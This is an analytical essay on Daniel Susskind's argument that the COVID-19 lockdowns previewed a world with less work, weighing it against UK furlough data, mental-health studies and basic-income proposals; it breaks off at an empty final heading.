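# Daniel Susskind on the COVID-19 pandemic as a preview of a world with less work

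## Susskind's argument before the pandemic, and what he wrote in 2020

Daniel Susskind is an economist at Balliol College, Oxford, who studies how technology, especially artificial intelligence, changes work. He earlier advised the British government in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, the Policy Unit at 10 Downing Street and the Cabinet Office. In January 2020 he published *A World Without Work*, a book about a future in which machines do so many tasks that there is too little well-paid work for everyone. By the end of March, governments across much of the world had ordered people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19, and millions had lost their work for reasons unrelated to machines.

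Susskind argued that the pandemic was an early look at the world with less work that he had described in his book. He first made the case in a newspaper article in March 2020, and made it most fully in a preface to the book's paperback edition, dated 30 September 2020. In the preface he also argued that only the state can share out income when wages fail to do so, and that the pandemic was probably speeding up automation. All of these claims depend on the book's argument.

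### Why machines have not yet caused lasting unemployment

Technological unemployment is the loss of work that occurs when machines take over tasks people were paid to do. John Maynard Keynes popularised the term in the 1930s, but Susskind recounts that people have panicked about it periodically since modern economic growth began. In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, expected computers and robots to do to people what the combustion engine had done to horses, which it pushed to the margins of economic life within a few decades (by 1912 New York had more cars than horses). This had not happened by 2020. Although machines had displaced many workers over the centuries, large pools of permanently displaced people had never formed.

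In an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the Los Angeles Review of Books, Susskind argued that a new technology both substitutes for people at some tasks and complements them by raising demand for their work at tasks that machines cannot do. Suppose a program takes over the calculations in a tax return. An accountant who used to charge for the arithmetic loses that income. But returns are now cheaper, so more people pay for one, and some of the new clients want advice that the program cannot give. If demand for advice grows enough, accountants end up with more work than before. In Susskind's view, people who worried about automation in the past saw the substituting effect but neglected the complementing one, which has been stronger so far.

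Many economists take that record as the best guide to what comes next. Susskind encountered this view while working in government, when he turned to economics for help with the future of work and found it far less useful than he had hoped. He thought the new technology looked too different from earlier technology for the record to be a good guide.

### Why he expects the balance to change

Susskind saw a difference in the range of tasks that machines could do. The standard account among economists came from David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who proposed looking at the tasks that make up a job instead of the job as a whole. They assumed that to automate a task, a programmer must get a person to explain how they do it and turn the explanation into rules. On that assumption, "routine" tasks are easy to automate because they are easy to explain, unlike "non-routine" tasks, which call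 for judgement, creativity, dealing with people or deft use of the hands.

The account fitted the evidence well. From the 1980s onwards, pay and employment grew for the most and least skilled workers and shrank for those in the middle, whose jobs turned out to contain the most routine tasks. Low-paid work held up because much of it consists of serving people and handling objects, tasks that are hard to write down as a set of rules.

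Then machines began to do non-routine tasks anyway. Susskind told Fitch about a Stanford University system that judges whether a mark on the skin is cancerous as accurately as leading dermatologists. Unlike a doctor, the system runs a pattern-recognition algorithm through 129,450 past cases to look for similarities, so nobody had to extract rules from a dermatologist to build it. Economists had also listed driving a car and identifying a bird from a glimpse as things machines could not do. Susskind concludes that these economists were wrong because they assumed a machine must copy the human method.

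The complementing force helps workers only as long as people, not machines, do the tasks for which demand has risen. In the earlier example, the accountant benefits only while the program cannot give advice. Once it can, the new clients still come, but their money no longer pays for an accountant's time. Workers can therefore lose out even while the complementing force persists, if machines meet a growing share of the demand it creates. Susskind worries that in the twenty-first century the substituting force will finally overtake the complementing force.

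### A gradual withering, with no "big bang"

Susskind warns that readers who expect a "technological big bang", after which large numbers of people wake up without work, will be disappointed. He cites a survey in which leading computer scientists gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but he finds this hard to believe. He expects that even at the end of the century there will be some tasks that machines cannot do, some that are not worth automating, and some that people would rather have a person do. For example, he notes that diners in good restaurants feel cheated when their coffee comes from a capsule machine, though they struggle to taste the difference in blind tests. When he wrote the book, he also doubted that anyone would soon build artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as wide-ranging as a person's.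 His argument does not depend on such a machine, because many narrow systems, each good at a few tasks, would be enough.

Susskind predicts that people will retreat to an ever smaller set of tasks, and that demand for their work will "wither away, gradually". He compares this to farming and manufacturing, which in many countries produce more than ever with far fewer workers, but still employ some.

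The comparison has limits, as Susskind himself says. It shows that a sector's output can rise while its employment falls. But most of the people who left the farms found work in factories and offices, and the disputed question is whether employment can fall the same way across the whole economy, with no other sector left to employ people.

Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak, chief economist of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), pressed him on this point in an interview of 27 October 2020, *A World Without Work with Daniel Susskind* (Carlsson-Szlezak, 2020). He argued that the owners of the machines must do something with their income. If they spend it, or buy assets from others who then spend the proceeds, some of the money should create demand for labour, perhaps for personal and bespoke services that nobody has thought of yet. Susskind partly agreed. He said he did not fear that all demand for labour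 would disappear, only that there might not be enough to employ everyone who wants a job.

Susskind's answer makes the claim more precise without giving much reason to believe it. Whether enough demand remains depends on how fast machines take on tasks compared with how fast spending on the remaining human tasks grows, and he offered no estimate of either. Carlsson-Szlezak also pointed out that automation makes goods cheaper, as it has with cars, so people other than the owners share in the gains. Susskind admitted that the book does not address this systematically. He replied that education and health care have become more expensive, especially in the United States, and, more convincingly, that low prices are of little help to someone without an adequate income.

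### Frictional and structural technological unemployment

Susskind divides technological unemployment into two kinds, and much of what he later wrote about the pandemic turns on the difference.

Frictional technological unemployment arises when there is work to do but people cannot take it up. The familiar cause is a lack of skills, as when a displaced factory worker is not qualified to work as a programmer. In Carlsson-Szlezak's interview, Susskind adds two more causes. People may live far from where new jobs appear, or they may stay unemployed rather than take work that conflicts with their identity.

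Structural technological unemployment is the more serious condition, in which there is not enough work for everyone who wants it. Retraining or moving house can help one person find a job, but it cannot make up the shortfall.

He expected frictional unemployment to dominate in the 2020s. In the BCG interview he said that it already existed and would be the main challenge "over the next decade or so", during which there would still be work for people to do. He gave Fitch a longer horizon, "the next couple of decades". In both conversations he concluded that education is the most important policy for now. A basic income, a regular payment from the state that does not depend on having a job, is his answer to structural unemployment, which he expected later.

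Susskind expects structural technological unemployment to develop as the century goes on, but he gives no more specific date. This forecast is hard to test, because a decade of full employment would not refute it.

### Sharing income, controlling Big Tech and finding meaning

Susskind argues that a world with less work would face three problems: how to share out income, how to restrain the political power of large technology companies, and how to find meaning in life.

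The problem of income arises because most people in rich economies rely on a job as their main, and often only, source of income. Susskind sees existing inequality as a sign that this arrangement is already under strain, since some people receive far less for their efforts than others. Technological unemployment would be "a more extreme version of that story", in which some workers receive nothing. He wants the state to take over part of the task of distributing income, an idea he calls the Big State.

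Susskind worries less about technology companies' profits and market share, which competition authorities already watch, than about their influence over how people live together. He mentioned to Carlsson-Szlezak Facebook's role in the 2016 American election and Twitter's effect on the information people see. He said economists have few tools for judging such influence, and he would give the task to a new authority independent of the state, because governments can abuse the same power.

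The problem of meaning follows from the common belief that work gives people a purpose as well as a wage. Susskind thinks the link between work and purpose is weaker than most people suppose, since many get little purpose from their jobs. Even so, he expects governments to need leisure policies, as they now have labour market policies. He told Fitch that the British state already has the beginnings of a leisure policy, because it keeps leading museums free and makes sure children can learn to swim.

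Susskind still calls the book optimistic. World output per person was about $10,720 a year when he wrote it, and at 2 per cent annual growth the next generation would be twice as rich. He thinks deciding how to divide such wealth is a better problem to have than that of earlier societies, which could not produce enough for everyone.

### His writings on the pandemic

Susskind published steadily through 2020, and not always on the same theme:

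- March: an article in the Financial Times proposing a temporary basic income, which Watkins (2020) described in *Could a universal basic income save the world?*
- April: a blog post on technology in the professions, Oxford University Press' *Why COVID-19 could change how we work* (2020)
- June: a short contribution to the International Monetary Fund's magazine Finance & Development, in Susskind, Manyika and colleagues (2020), *Life Post–COVID-19*
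- August: an essay in the Oxford Review of Economic Policy, Susskind and Vines (2020), *The economics of the COVID-19 pandemic*
- About September (exact date uncertain): an essay for WIRED UK, Susskind (2020), *Covid-19 has shown how easy it is to automate white-collar work*
- 30 September: the preface to the paperback of *A World Without Work*
- 27 October: the BCG interview with Carlsson-Szlezak

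The argument that the pandemic had produced a world with less work appears only in the Financial Times article, the preface and the interview. Susskind was already making it in the March article, where he wrote, as Watkins quotes him, that robots might not have taken all the jobs yet, "but the pandemic is decimating the demand that those jobs rely upon". Until then, he had thought of basic income as an imperfect answer to a challenge that "we do not yet face".

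By September he had widened the claim beyond income. In the preface he also applies it to the book's other two problems, technology companies and meaning. The interview four weeks later adds little. He repeats the point about lost demand in almost the same words and quotes the same remark by Andrew Yang, a former American presidential candidate. Yang had campaigned on the threat of automation and now joked that he should have been talking about a pandemic.

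The other texts mention the argument only briefly or leave it out. The April post is about how doctors, lawyers and teachers work and does not discuss the quantity of work. The WIRED UK essay is also about how people work. Susskind says that most white-collar workers are doing their usual jobs at a distance ("this is just working from home"), and he raises the prospect of less work only by saying that employers now have a stronger incentive to automate.

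In his contribution to Finance & Development, Susskind takes a different view of the crisis, saying it reveals faults that already exist, such as the low pay of key workers and the unequal toll of the disease. He expects many problems of the next decade to be more extreme versions of present ones, much as his book treats technological unemployment as a more extreme version of inequality. His essay with the economist David Vines introduces a journal issue on emergency policies and international cooperation. Oxford University Press's *The emerging economic themes of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), an October blog post about the same issue, lists three themes, none of which is automation.

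In the BCG interview, Susskind said that the pandemic had put people in a world with less work, and also that there would be work for them to do for the next decade or so. These statements are compatible only if the shortage of work in 2020 was temporary, and Susskind writes in the preface that "we are only temporary visitors in a world with less work".

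## How the pandemic resembled a world with less work, and how it differed

Susskind argues that losing work to the pandemic had similar consequences to losing it to automation, though the causes differed. In the preface, he writes that work disappeared in 2020 "not because that work has been automated" but because lockdowns, social distancing and self-isolation destroyed the demand that so many jobs relied on. Waiters lose their pay whether their restaurant closes or a machine takes their job. Andrew Yang joked that he should have warned about a pandemic instead of automation, and Susskind thought the joke made the point well. He called the months of lockdown a "frightening preview" of the future his book describes and a "pilot scheme" in how to respond to it. Nobody had planned or wanted the scheme, he said, but it had taught a good deal.

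J. Jesse Ramírez, who teaches American studies at the University of St. Gallen, used the same remark against Yang. In the UCD Clinton Institute's *Where Are The Pandemic Robots?*, he wrote that Yang and other forecasters of automation were "almost right, but for very wrong reasons". Tens of millions of Americans had lost their jobs, but robots were not staffing hospitals, stocking shelves or driving buses. People still did that work, and state governments exempted them from lockdown because it was essential. Many of them held jobs that forecasters had expected machines to take.

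Ramírez does not mention Susskind, who expects machines to take over tasks across decades and did not predict robots in supermarkets by 2020. The objection still points to a difference between the pandemic and the future Susskind describes. He expects work to become scarce because machines can do it, whereas in 2020 there was plenty of work that only people could do, and governments stopped them from doing much of it. Ramírez likens the closed workplaces and travel bans to a general strike enforced by the state, and the fall in spending to a mass consumer boycott. Susskind stresses lost demand, but he also notes that many people could not work because the virus spreads through personal contact and in poorly ventilated factories and warehouses. Their work still existed but was unsafe or forbidden, so this was not what he calls structural technological unemployment.

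### Income

The parallel is closest on income, since people who live on their wages soon run into financial trouble when they cannot work, whatever the reason. That is true in any recession, but this one was exceptionally fast. Wang, Kamerāde and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Reduced Working Hours and Furlough Policies*, cite official figures showing that weekly hours worked in the UK fell by a fifth, from 1,052 million in February 2020 to 841 million in April.

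The pandemic is a much weaker guide to how much income a world with less work would have to share. Suppose a bakery sells £10,000 of bread a week and pays £5,000 of that in wages. If machines take over most of the baking and cut the wage bill to £1,000, the bakery still sells £10,000 of bread. The £4,000 saved on wages goes to the people who own or supply the machines, and the state can tax it and pass some of it on to the bakers. If a lockdown shuts the bakery instead, the bakers lose their wages and nobody else receives that money.

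Susskind told Benedict King, in *The Best Books on the Future of Work*, that technological unemployment would be "a symptom of success", because it would come with greater prosperity than ever before. The unemployment of 2020 came with falling output instead. He notes in the preface that American output fell between April and June more sharply than at any time since the Second World War, and that British output dropped back to its level of July 2002, wiping out almost 18 years of growth. He does not discuss how this difference affects his comparison. Governments borrowed to support people without wages, so the pandemic tested whether a state could get money to them, but not whether it could collect that money from people whom automation had made rich.

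Susskind concedes that the pandemic's shortage of work was temporary, but he says less about how quickly it arrived. He predicts that work will decline gradually, and he tells readers not to expect a technological "big bang". The pace of the pandemic looked more like the big bang. In the preface, he describes vast numbers of workers who woke up to find themselves without a job, which is almost exactly how he describes the big bang.

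The loss of work in the pandemic was also temporary, unlike the one Susskind describes. Wang and colleagues report that weekly hours recovered to around 1,000 million in 2021. Unemployment rose only from 3.8 per cent in 2019 to 5.1 per cent at the end of 2020, and returned to its earlier level the following year. Many who stopped work in 2020 had a job to go back to. Savings or a mortgage holiday can support a household for a few months without wages, but not through a permanent shortage of work.

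### Technology companies

Susskind notes that at one point in 2020 five technology companies made up more than 20 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies listed in the United States. Apple alone was worth more than the combined companies of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. These figures measure economic power, but his main concern is political power.

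Susskind writes, in discussing political power, that arguments about data privacy had "quietly disappeared". To control the virus, many countries allowed CCTV footage, smartphone locations and credit-card histories to be collected and analysed on a huge scale. Susskind accepts that the threat may have required this, and asks for proper scrutiny later. But he cites no evidence that the arguments had faded, and his examples concern governments at least as much as companies.

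The pandemic also lacked the link Susskind draws between technology companies and the loss of work, which makes his parallel about these companies the weakest. As he explained to King, the technologies that displace workers also change how people live together. Driverless cars threaten the jobs of several million American truck drivers, and a car that can never exceed the speed limit or park on a double yellow line takes a decision away from its owner. Technology companies prospered in 2020 while millions of people lost their jobs, but the companies had not taken those jobs.

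### Meaning

Susskind found support in the pandemic for his doubts about the link between work and purpose. Some people who lost their jobs were more devastated than the loss of income could explain, while others were relieved to escape jobs that were not worth the wages. These are anecdotes, and he does not say how common either reaction was. He gave King survey figures for ordinary times: almost 70 per cent of American workers are not engaged in their work or are actively disengaged from it, and almost 40 per cent of people in the UK think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world.

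Susskind was less sure what people would do instead of working. In the UK, so many took up baking, DIY and gardening that flour, timber and bedding plants ran short. People also began to talk publicly about how to spend idle time, the value of family and community, and whether city life was worth having. Susskind thought these conversations felt new and reached unsatisfying conclusions because working life had long distracted people from the questions. He told King that many people have a better sense of what gainful employment looks like than of "gainful unemployment".

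Another explanation for the unsatisfying conclusions is that people were frightened and could not go out. Wang and colleagues cite a small 1980s study of factory workers who filled a seven-week lay-off with travel, sport and seeing friends. Lockdown banned many of those activities and left many people, especially women, looking after and teaching their children all day. Susskind also notes that depression among UK adults almost doubled at the start of the pandemic, and that text messages to an American government mental health hotline rose by almost 1,000 per cent. Neither figure separates people who had lost their work from those still working, so both are weak evidence about life without work.

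### How furloughed workers fared

A fairer test compares people who lived through the same lockdown with and without work. The UK's furlough scheme made this possible, as the state paid up to 80 per cent of the wages of employees who stayed on the payroll. *Cut Hours, Not People* (Burchell, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used the Understanding Society COVID-19 survey, which follows a nationally representative panel of households, to compare people's work in January and February 2020 with their work in April (7,149 people) and May (6,216). Respondents also answered 12 standard questions on topics such as sleep, anxiety and confidence. Those who gave four or more worrying answers were considered "at risk" of poor mental health.

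| Work situation, May 2020 | Estimated chance of being at risk (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in full-time work | 28.0 | 1.5 |
| Moved from full-time to part-time work | 29.7 | 4.6 |
| On furlough | 26.8 | 1.8 |
| Unemployed before and during the pandemic | 30.7 | 8.4 |
| Left paid work during the pandemic | 57.7 | 8.5 |

People on furlough were doing no worse than people in full-time work, but those who had left paid work were about twice as likely to be at risk of poor mental health. The 57.7 per cent figure for this group is rough, because it made up only about 2 per cent of the May sample, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. This difference does not prove that losing work caused the distress. Burchell and colleagues measured mental health only once for each comparison, and people who were already unwell may have been more likely to lose their jobs.

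This result supports Susskind up to a point. On average, people who went weeks without working felt no worse than those who kept working. But they still had an employer and most of their pay, and a furloughed chef could still call herself a chef. In a world with too little work, people without work would have no job to return to. Money alone does not seem to explain why people without a job fared worse. In April, people who had left paid work scored 3.09 points worse on a 36-point scale than full-time workers, and adjusting for household income reduced the gap only to 2.60.

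The best-known explanation for the rest comes from Marie Jahoda, who led a study of Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose flax mill closed in 1930. By 1932 three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in work. Susskind told King that the villagers became apathetic, borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political parties, and that researchers on street corners noted that men without work walked more slowly. Jahoda later argued that a job provides a timetable, enforced activity, company, a shared purpose and status as well as a wage. Susskind treats her study as a starting point and replies that the value people place on work has varied greatly. Sparta, for example, banned its citizens from productive work.

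If Jahoda is right, furlough should do some harm, because it preserves the wage but takes away most of the other things work provides. Wang and colleagues expected furloughed workers to fare better than people who had lost their jobs but worse than those still working. They followed 4,908 people from before the pandemic to April 2020. Men on furlough fared as well as men at work, and both fared better than men who had lost or left their jobs. Women's mental health declined significantly in every group, and those who kept their jobs did not do significantly better than those who lost them. Hours of housework and childcare did not explain the difference between the sexes. The researchers suggest that women may have had more reason to fear redundancy or carried more of the emotional strain at home.

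April was also very early. Burchell and colleagues warn of a possible "honeymoon period" in which overworked people enjoy the break. *Effects of the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme (Furlough) on Lifestyle Health-Related Behaviors*, a small study of 91 lorry drivers surveyed between May and July 2020, fits that description. The 44 drivers on furlough slept longer and visited nature more often, and their anxiety fell during lockdown but returned to its old level once they were back at work. This is some evidence for the relief Susskind describes, though the drivers may have felt better because they had a break from lorry driving in particular.

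Other research is less encouraging. *Predictors of psychological well-being during imposed prolonged absence from work* notes that furloughed workers had a higher risk of poor mental health than people who stayed in work. Its own survey of furloughed workers found greater wellbeing among those with more personal resources, measured as a combination of resilience, ability to cope and sense of purpose. Those who feared for their jobs were more anxious. In Sweden, *Job loss and job instability during the COVID-19 pandemic*, by Blomqvist, Högnäs and colleagues, found that job loss and downsizing were associated with poorer mental health, while furlough did not appear to be. However, Swedish furlough took the form of short-time work, so this finding applies to working less rather than to not working at all.

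Working less may be a more relevant case than not working at all, since Susskind expects some work to remain. Burchell (2020), in *Short-time working*, reports that going from no paid work to eight hours a week greatly improves people's mental health, and that further hours add little or nothing. This suggests that a society with half as much work could be about as content as today's if it shared the hours out, but far less content if half its people had no work. Burchell sees no evidence that a world largely without work could function, because neither leisure nor volunteering has proved a substitute for a job. The later paper he co-wrote with Wang and others gives slightly more reason for hope, citing research in which volunteering reduced the harm of unemployment where welfare benefits were generous.

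### More hopeful readings

Kate Soper, a philosopher who argues for an economy less devoted to growth, saw something desirable in the same months. Soper (2020), in *The pandemic is an opportunity to reconsider what makes a good life*, wrote that shorter hours and less commuting had given people an insight into "a less work-driven society". People volunteered for the health service in large numbers, and household spending fell by a fifth. She cited a YouGov poll from the end of June in which only 6 per cent favoured a return to the pre-pandemic economy.

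Soper acknowledged that the shutdown had painful and tragic effects and was no model for a greener economy. But some of her evidence is weak. People spent less partly because the shops were shut, and many stopped commuting because they were working from home, not because they were working less. Voters who want a different economy also may not want to work fewer hours.

Maheen Behrana (2021), in *Covid-19 and (less) work?*, argued that furlough had offered a glimpse of a society in which income need not depend on work. She expected fewer jobs after the pandemic and saw no point in creating new ones just to keep people busy. People could instead share the work that needed doing and have more time for family, friends and leisure. Like Susskind, she valued useful unpaid work, such as answering calls on a suicide prevention helpline.

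Soper and Behrana described what less work might be like for people whose income was safe, whereas Susskind was frightened by how many people would have no income once their wages stopped. Behrana recognised that furlough had only partly removed that fear. She wrote that, for many workers, the payments did not cover basic living costs and the prospect of redundancy was a major source of anxiety.

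## What he concluded about the state, furlough and basic income

In the interview with Carlsson-Szlezak, Susskind distinguished his Big State from the big states of the twentieth century, in which officials with "blueprints of the entire economy" tried to direct what everyone produced. He said this "didn't end well at all". His Big State would leave production alone and redistribute the income from it. strategy+business' *A brave new workless world*, a review of the book, lists further tasks for the Big State, such as investing surplus revenue in funds and passing laws to shorten hours and raise wages as work becomes scarcer.

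In the preface, Susskind wrote that the pandemic had "proven that there is no credible alternative" to the Big State. His evidence was that governments had all responded to lost wages in much the same way. Their schemes differed in detail, but each involved "a vastly bigger state providing an income to those without work". To support the unemployed and the wider economy, the United States had by September 2020 borrowed more than five times what it borrowed at the height of the 2007–8 financial crisis. The UK's furlough scheme, he wrote, covered 9.6 million workers at one point, over a third of all employees.

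### How the furlough scheme worked

The chancellor, Rishi Sunak, announced the scheme on 20 March 2020, three days before the first national lockdown, and employers could apply from 20 April. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, and HMRC, the tax authority, describe the rules in *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023). An employer put staff on temporary leave and claimed a grant worth 80 per cent of their usual wages, up to £2,500 a month each, so the cap affected anyone earning more than £37,500 a year. The employer had to pass the grant on to the employees, who stayed on the payroll but at first could not work for the firm. To limit fraud, the scheme initially covered only people who were on a payroll by 19 March, so some who had just changed jobs missed out.

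From 1 July 2020, "flexible furlough" allowed people to return for as many hours as their employer needed, while the state paid for the hours they did not work. The government also began to shift part of the cost to employers. From August they had to cover their own National Insurance and pension contributions for furloughed staff, and from September they had to pay part of the wages as well. In November, when the government tightened restrictions again, it went back to paying the full 80 per cent of wages, and it asked employers to contribute to wages again from July 2021. The scheme closed on 30 September 2021. HM Treasury and HMRC give the example of an employee on £28,000 a year, or £2,333 a month, who did no work throughout:

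| Period | State's monthly payment towards wages | Employer's minimum monthly payment towards wages |
|---|---|---|
| March to August 2020 | £1,867 | £0 |
| September 2020 | £1,633 | £233 |
| October 2020 | £1,400 | £467 |
| November 2020 to June 2021 | £1,867 | £0 |
| July 2021 | £1,633 | £233 |
| August and September 2021 | £1,400 | £467 |

According to the final totals in HMRC's *Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme statistics* (2021), the scheme supported 11.7 million jobs, held by 10.8 million people, and employers claimed £70.0 billion. Susskind's figure of 9.6 million counts every job furloughed at any point from March to June 2020. The number furloughed at any one time peaked at 8.9 million on 8 May, still close to a third of employees. Grants to self-employed people brought the total cost of replacing lost earnings to £97 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.K. Spent £69 Billion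 Supporting Furloughed Employees*.

Britain sent most of this money through employers, whereas much of the American support went straight to individuals. Prabhakar (2020), in *Universal basic income and Covid-19*, describes the first round of stimulus cheques, which gave $1,200 per person and up to $500 for each child under 16, but nothing to people earning more than $99,000. Congress also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July 2020. An American who had permanently lost a job could receive both payments, but a British employee could stay on furlough only while an employer kept the job open. The American payments were therefore closer to the support a Big State would have to provide.

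### The proposal for £1,000 a month

Susskind's own proposal in March 2020 was simpler than either country's policy. In the Financial Times, as Watkins reports, he suggested paying everyone £1,000 a month for as long as the emergency lasted. He put the cost at about £66 billion a month, a fraction of the nearly £500 billion bailout the UK had needed in the 2008 financial crisis.

At £1,000 each, £66 billion a month would have paid for 66 million people, roughly the whole British population, including children. A family of four would have received £4,000 a month. The payments would have passed £500 billion in under eight months and reached £792 billion over a full year. One month of payments would have cost almost as much as the furlough scheme did in 19 months, though they would also have reached many people whom furlough missed, such as the self-employed and those already out of work.

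The comparison with the bailout also makes the proposal look more affordable than it is, because most of the £500 billion package consisted of loans and guarantees. A government may get loans back and may never have to pay out on guarantees, but it recovers a basic income only through tax. UBI Lab Network's *A proposal for an Emergency Universal Basic Income (UBI) during Covid-19* uses a figure of £137 billion for spending on the bailout. Susskind's payments would have passed that amount early in the third month. The network's own plan would have cost £69 billion over an initial three months and £118 billion over two further months of larger payments, meant to stimulate a recovery. The network points out that each sum is smaller than £137 billion, but the two add up to £187 billion.

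There was still a good case for a temporary payment. Watkins notes that critics usually object to basic income because it discourages work and costs too much. Both objections were weaker in March 2020, when the government was asking people to stop working and had just promised £330 billion in loan guarantees to business. A universal payment is also simple, which matters when officials have little time to work out who needs help. Even Julian Jessop, a fellow of the IEA, a free-market think tank, supported a temporary universal payment, although he thought the usual objections to a permanent one still fully applied.

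Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative work and pensions secretary, agreed that the government should spend heavily but said basic income was as "redundant" as it had always been. The Centre for Social Justice, a think tank he founded, had estimated that paying everyone even £5,000 a year would cost £260 billion annually. That was more than twice the National Health Service budget, and the payment would be worth a third of the poverty line. Much of the money would go to people who did not need it. The government could reduce the payment for higher earners, but this would require a new benefits system, which a civil servant told Duncan Smith would take close to a year to build.

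Torsten Bell of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, called the proposal "understandable" but "misguided". He argued that the state had almost no capacity left for new tasks, so it should use existing systems to get money to the families most in need. He wanted more protection for the self-employed, and higher sick pay that also covered the two million workers who earned too little to qualify. Prabhakar's figures support Bell's case for targeting, since a third of employees in the lowest-paid tenth worked in sectors that had shut down, compared with 5 per cent in the highest-paid tenth.

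Bell's practical objection was the stronger one, and some supporters of basic income have since conceded it. The Citizen's Basic Income Trust says the government could not have introduced an emergency basic income because it had no database of all eligible residents and their bank accounts. Furlough avoided this problem and replaced wages quickly because employers already reported their payrolls to HMRC and knew how to pay their staff.

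### Solidarity and the conditional basic income

The March proposal also conflicted with Susskind's book, in which he rejects an unconditional basic income. He explained to Carlsson-Szlezak that such a payment solves the "distribution problem" but does not address the "contribution problem". In his view, people are willing to support one another because they feel everyone is doing their share, through work and taxes or at least by looking for a job. If many people received an income and gave nothing back, that feeling might disappear. He therefore prefers a conditional basic income, paid partly in return for a non-economic contribution to society.

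As evidence that this could work, Susskind said that 15 million people in the UK volunteer regularly, about half the number of employees. Andy Haldane of the Bank of England had estimated the value of volunteering at about £50 billion a year, similar to the output of the energy sector. The strategy+business review lists other activities that might count, such as caring, education, art and politics, but adds that Susskind finds it hard to say exactly what should qualify. Carlsson-Szlezak objected that a task assigned by the community differs from volunteering because someone else decides what is worthwhile. Susskind accepted that people would owe part of their spare time to society and could use only the rest as they liked.

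An emergency payment does not raise the worry about solidarity during a lockdown. The usual resentment is towards people who could work and choose not to, but in April 2020 the government wanted as many people as possible to stay at home. Staying at home helped to protect others, so it was arguably a non-economic contribution of the kind Susskind wants to reward. Nurses and bus drivers, who took greater risks, would have received the same £1,000 on top of their wages.

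This defence fails once restrictions end, because people who could take a job would be drawing the same payment as those who did. Susskind proposed a temporary payment but hoped for more. Watkins reports that he thought it could lead to "revolutionary" changes, as the Beveridge reforms did after the Second World War, with the creation of the NHS and the expansion of National Insurance. A lasting version would need the conditions set out in his book to avoid the problem he warns about there.

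The furlough scheme did not raise this problem, because it paid only people who already had a job. It paid most of them four-fifths of their previous wage, so someone on £15,000 a year received £1,000 a month and someone on £30,000 received £2,000. The state did not have to decide how much each person deserved or needed, because it relied on what the labour market had been paying them. A Big State would have to make that decision before long, since a young person who had never found work would have no previous wage on which to base a payment.

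### Replacing wages when the jobs are gone

Furlough served its purpose well. *What happened to furloughed employees after the CJRS closed*, by the OBR, the UK's official budget forecaster, describes that purpose as a bridge to keep employees attached to their employers until sales recovered. HM Treasury and HMRC, which ran the scheme, estimate that it directly protected about 4 million jobs and produced benefits worth around four times its cost to society, and that extra tax revenue reduced its net cost to the public finances to about £25 billion. They acknowledge that these estimates are uncertain. Outside government, Resolution Foundation's *Job well done* (2021) also called the scheme a great success, noting that the worst recession for 300 years had produced the smallest rise in unemployment of any in living memory.

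Most of these benefits depended on the jobs coming back. Suppose the state pays a furloughed waiter £1,000 a month for six months. The restaurant then reopens with its staff in place, the waiter earns a wage again, and the state collects tax on it. If a machine has taken the waiter's job and there is no other job available, the state must keep paying £1,000 a month indefinitely and collects no tax on wages. The scheme's low net cost is therefore a poor guide to the cost of supporting people whose work has gone for good.

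The government did not intend furlough to support such people. HM Treasury and HMRC explain that, as restrictions eased, the scheme's aim shifted towards getting people back to productive work. Flexible furlough and rising employer contributions were meant to encourage people to leave jobs with no reasonable prospects for jobs where they were needed. That is a sensible response to what Susskind calls frictional technological unemployment, in which there is work elsewhere. In structural technological unemployment, there would be too few jobs to move to, and withdrawing support would leave many people with no income.

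The furlough scheme also did not last long enough to test permanent support. When it closed, 329,000 jobs had been on furlough continuously since March 2020, 28 per cent of all jobs still furloughed. Even the employees in these jobs had received support for only about a year and a half.

Susskind's claim of proof is therefore too strong. The pandemic showed that a state can replace millions of wages within weeks, and no employer, charity or insurer did anything on that scale. But governments had a special reason to pay in 2020, because they had forbidden much of the work. Lockdown also did not test some of the alternatives. A country with too little work could share it out through shorter hours, which was impossible in businesses that had closed. It could also give everyone a stake in the companies that own the machines, which would have been little use as emergency relief. The state might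 have to organise either policy, so both could fit within a broad idea of the Big State, but they would reduce the need for it to pay people an income directly.

Carlsson-Szlezak raised a separate doubt about whether the state could be trusted with such a large role when its institutions were "politically contested, perhaps as never before". Susskind replied that the state must share out income if the labour market cannot. This argument by elimination gives no reason to think that the state would do so fairly or continue after a change of government.

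### Attitudes to spending after the emergency

By October 2020, Susskind thought the politics of spending had changed. He told Carlsson-Szlezak that the austerity arguments that had dominated the previous decade in Europe now seemed to belong to a "parallel economic universe". He said that basic income had gone from being viewed with suspicion to being a mainstream idea "quite literally overnight", and that governments had a "more permissive policy space" than six or nine months earlier.

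There was some evidence for this in March 2020, when Watkins reported that some MPs from different parties were calling for a basic income and that the prime minister had not ruled it out. But supporters had very different payments in mind. The magazine Prospect described a permanent scheme from the think tank Compass that would start at £60 a week for adults under 65 and £40 for children, or £10,400 a year for a family of four. That is less than a quarter of what the same family would have received at Susskind's emergency rate. Compass had ruled out a more generous scheme because of its cost, its effect on incentives to work and the number of people it would leave worse off.

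Prabhakar doubted that the change would last. He noted that a decade of austerity had followed the financial crisis of 2007–8, and said the government might make similar choices after the pandemic. He concluded that COVID-19 at best made a case for temporary emergency payments, and was unlikely to change the main arguments about a permanent basic income.

Events have mostly supported him. The British government closed the furlough scheme in September 2021 without replacing it with a basic income, and in October it withdrew the extra £20 a week it had added to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, at the start of the pandemic. In the United States, the last federal supplements to unemployment benefits expired in September 2021. Voters and politicians had accepted enormous spending in an emergency, but this did not lead to lasting support for people without work.

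### What Susskind has said since

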